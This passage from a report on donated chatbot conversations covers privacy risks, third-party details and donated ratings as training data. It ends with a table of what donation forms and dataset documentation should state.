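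Detectors of this kind look for names, numbers and addresses, so they miss disclosures that contain none. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for a small dose. Another wrote that their parents were divorcing and that they felt lonely. To find such cases, Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-4 label the conversations for eleven sensitive topics. Almost 15 per cent mentioned a sensitive topic, such as sexual preferences or drug use, that falls outside the usual categories of personal information. The researchers checked 20 flagged conversations for each topic and found that, on average, 87 per cent of the labels were right. This check measures false alarms but not missed cases, so the true share could be higher or lower.

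Stories are particularly hard to judge. A detector can flag a name in an erotic story, but it cannot determine whether the name belongs to an invented character or to the user's neighbour. The story may also reveal the user's sexual preferences, even if every name is invented.

The codes that replaced IP addresses create another risk because they stay the same across conversations and so link a person's chats. If someone pastes a signed job application into one conversation, a reader can connect the name on it to a health question from the same address.

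InVivoGPT shows that a longer history can reveal a lot about a donor. GPT-4o detected personal data in 35 per cent of the collection's conversations. The share of donors who disclosed something personal in a given month rose from 60–70 per cent at first to over 90 per cent by mid-2025. Leaving out the profile file removes a donor's registered name and email address, but not what they wrote about themselves.

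### Other people in the conversation

Information about family or friends appeared in 12.8 per cent of exchanges in InVivoGPT. In WildChat, an academic pasted a recommendation letter that included a student's mark, and an employee pasted a message that named a business contact and the price he had agreed to. The student and the contact had no say in whether these texts became public.

ShareLM lets anyone report a published conversation that violates another person's privacy. This is a weak protection, because the person affected would first have to know that the conversation was there. It's better to ask donors to remove other people's details before release, and to check a sample by hand before then too. Replacing names may not be enough, since "my sister, the only vet in our village" identifies someone without naming her.

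Some research questions do not require the text of the messages. The Psychonomic Society's *Donate your messaging data without donating your secrets* describes a study in which people donated information about their messages, such as how many words each person sent. The data still showed known patterns of social contact. Similarly, a company can measure how often people click thumbs-down on long answers using only the ratings and the lengths. This approach works for some parts of an audit but not for training a reward model, which requires the text.

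*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes that people decide as a group on uses of data that affect many of them. A "consent assembly" of ordinary people would hear evidence, deliberate and reach a decision. For example, people with a rare illness might decide whether a company may use conversations about the illness. The proposal is conceptual and leaves trials to later research. An assembly could set limits that individual donors would not think of, but a majority vote would not mean that those who disagreed had consented.

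### Donated ratings as training data

Donation gives a company clearer permission than a thumbs click does, and it lets the company collect facts about the donors that ordinary logs lack. InVivoGPT has the further advantage that people gave their ratings before anyone offered to buy them, since paying for each new rating would encourage people to click without reading. WildChat's users knew from the start that others might read their chats, which may have changed what they wrote.

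The main drawback is the small number of ratings. Karnam and colleagues do not report how many they received. If the 300 donors rated 0.6 per cent of exchanges, as Google developers did with an internal coding assistant, they would have about 5,000 ratings. Anthropic's study of Claude used nearly nine times as many from each month. But 5,000 ratings could help to correct a specific fault, since reversing 1,000 votes was enough to change how a reward model judged refusals on LMArena.

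Donated histories also contain implicit feedback. InVivoGPT's conversations have six exchanges on average, compared with 1.7 in WildChat, so users had more chances to correct an answer or ask again.

Removing sensitive chats would leave gaps in donated data, as it does in a company's own logs. In InVivoGPT, 10.1 per cent of conversations were about health, and about 51 per cent of those contained personal data. Dropping every conversation with personal data would remove 35 per cent of the total and reduce the share about health to about 7.6 per cent. Conversations about mental health would also become rarer.

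Donors who withhold chats create a similar gap, but the company can measure it. *WhatsApp Explorer* asks donors a few questions about up to five message threads, including ones they chose not to share. A chatbot company could ask donors for the topic of each chat they withheld and whether they had liked the answers, without seeing the text. If a third of the withheld chats were about relationships but only a tenth of the donated ones were, the company would know its data under-represented relationships.

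The company also has to check that the exported files are complete. European law requires platforms to give people a full copy of their personal data. But in *Fulfilling data access obligations*, Hase, Ausloos and colleagues (2024) reviewed twelve donation projects involving services such as YouTube, TikTok and Netflix, and found that in all twelve the platforms had failed to explain whether the files were complete. An auditor can test this by rating several answers on a test account, requesting a copy of the data, and checking that every rating appears.

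For these reasons, donated ratings are more useful for checking a company's feedback than for replacing it. Donors can explain why they clicked, which the company can't learn from an anonymous log. They can also judge answers they never rated. If 300 donors each reviewed 20 randomly chosen unrated answers, the company could use the 6,000 judgements to estimate the propensities it needs to correct the ratings in its own logs.

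### What the form and the documentation should state

The table lists the minimum information to include in a donation form, so that people know what they are agreeing to, and in the dataset's documentation, so that later users know what those people agreed to. "Law" means the EU's data protection rules, "research ethics" means what review boards normally expect of studies with human participants, and "cases" means a problem that arose in one of these collections.

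| Item | Where to state it | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is collecting the data and for what purpose, with commercial training as a separate choice | Both | Law |
| Who else will receive the data, and how long they may keep it | Both | Law |
| How to withdraw | Both | Law |
| A request for explicit consent to use sensitive details, such as those about health | Form | Law |
| The wording each donor accepted, and the date | Documentation | Law: the company must be able to prove consent |
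| The risks, the payment, and that taking part is voluntary | Form | Research ethics |
| How donors were recruited, and who approved the study | Documentation | Research ethics |
| Which files the donation includes, and whether ratings are among them | Both | Cases: InVivoGPT |
| When it becomes impossible to remove every copy | Both | Cases: ShareLM |
| How to handle details about other people | Form | Cases: WildChat |
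| How personal details were removed, and how many a human check still found | Documentation | Cases: WildChat |
| How many people contributed, and the share from the most active | Documentation | Cases: WildChat |
| How many chats were removed or withheld, by topic | Documentation | Cases: InVivoGPT |

The categories overlap. For example, research ethics also requires a way to withdraw, and the law requires a company to tell people what data it collects. A standard form would make agreements easier to compare across datasets. *One Form to Rule Them All* (Rossi, 2025) discusses a European form for data altruism, the voluntary sharing of data for the public good, with a focus on healthcare. A company that wants conversations for a commercial chatbot would need different wording, because people may be willing to help medical research but not to improve a product.

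A complete form can still confuse people. For *Meaningful informed consent?*, Groot Kormelink, Houwing and colleagues (2025) asked twenty people to think aloud while donating data from services such as Google and Facebook. A company could test its own form this way, then ask each person whether the form lets it publish their chats, train a product on them, or keep them after the person withdraws. If several people answer wrongly, the company should rewrite the form before collecting any data.
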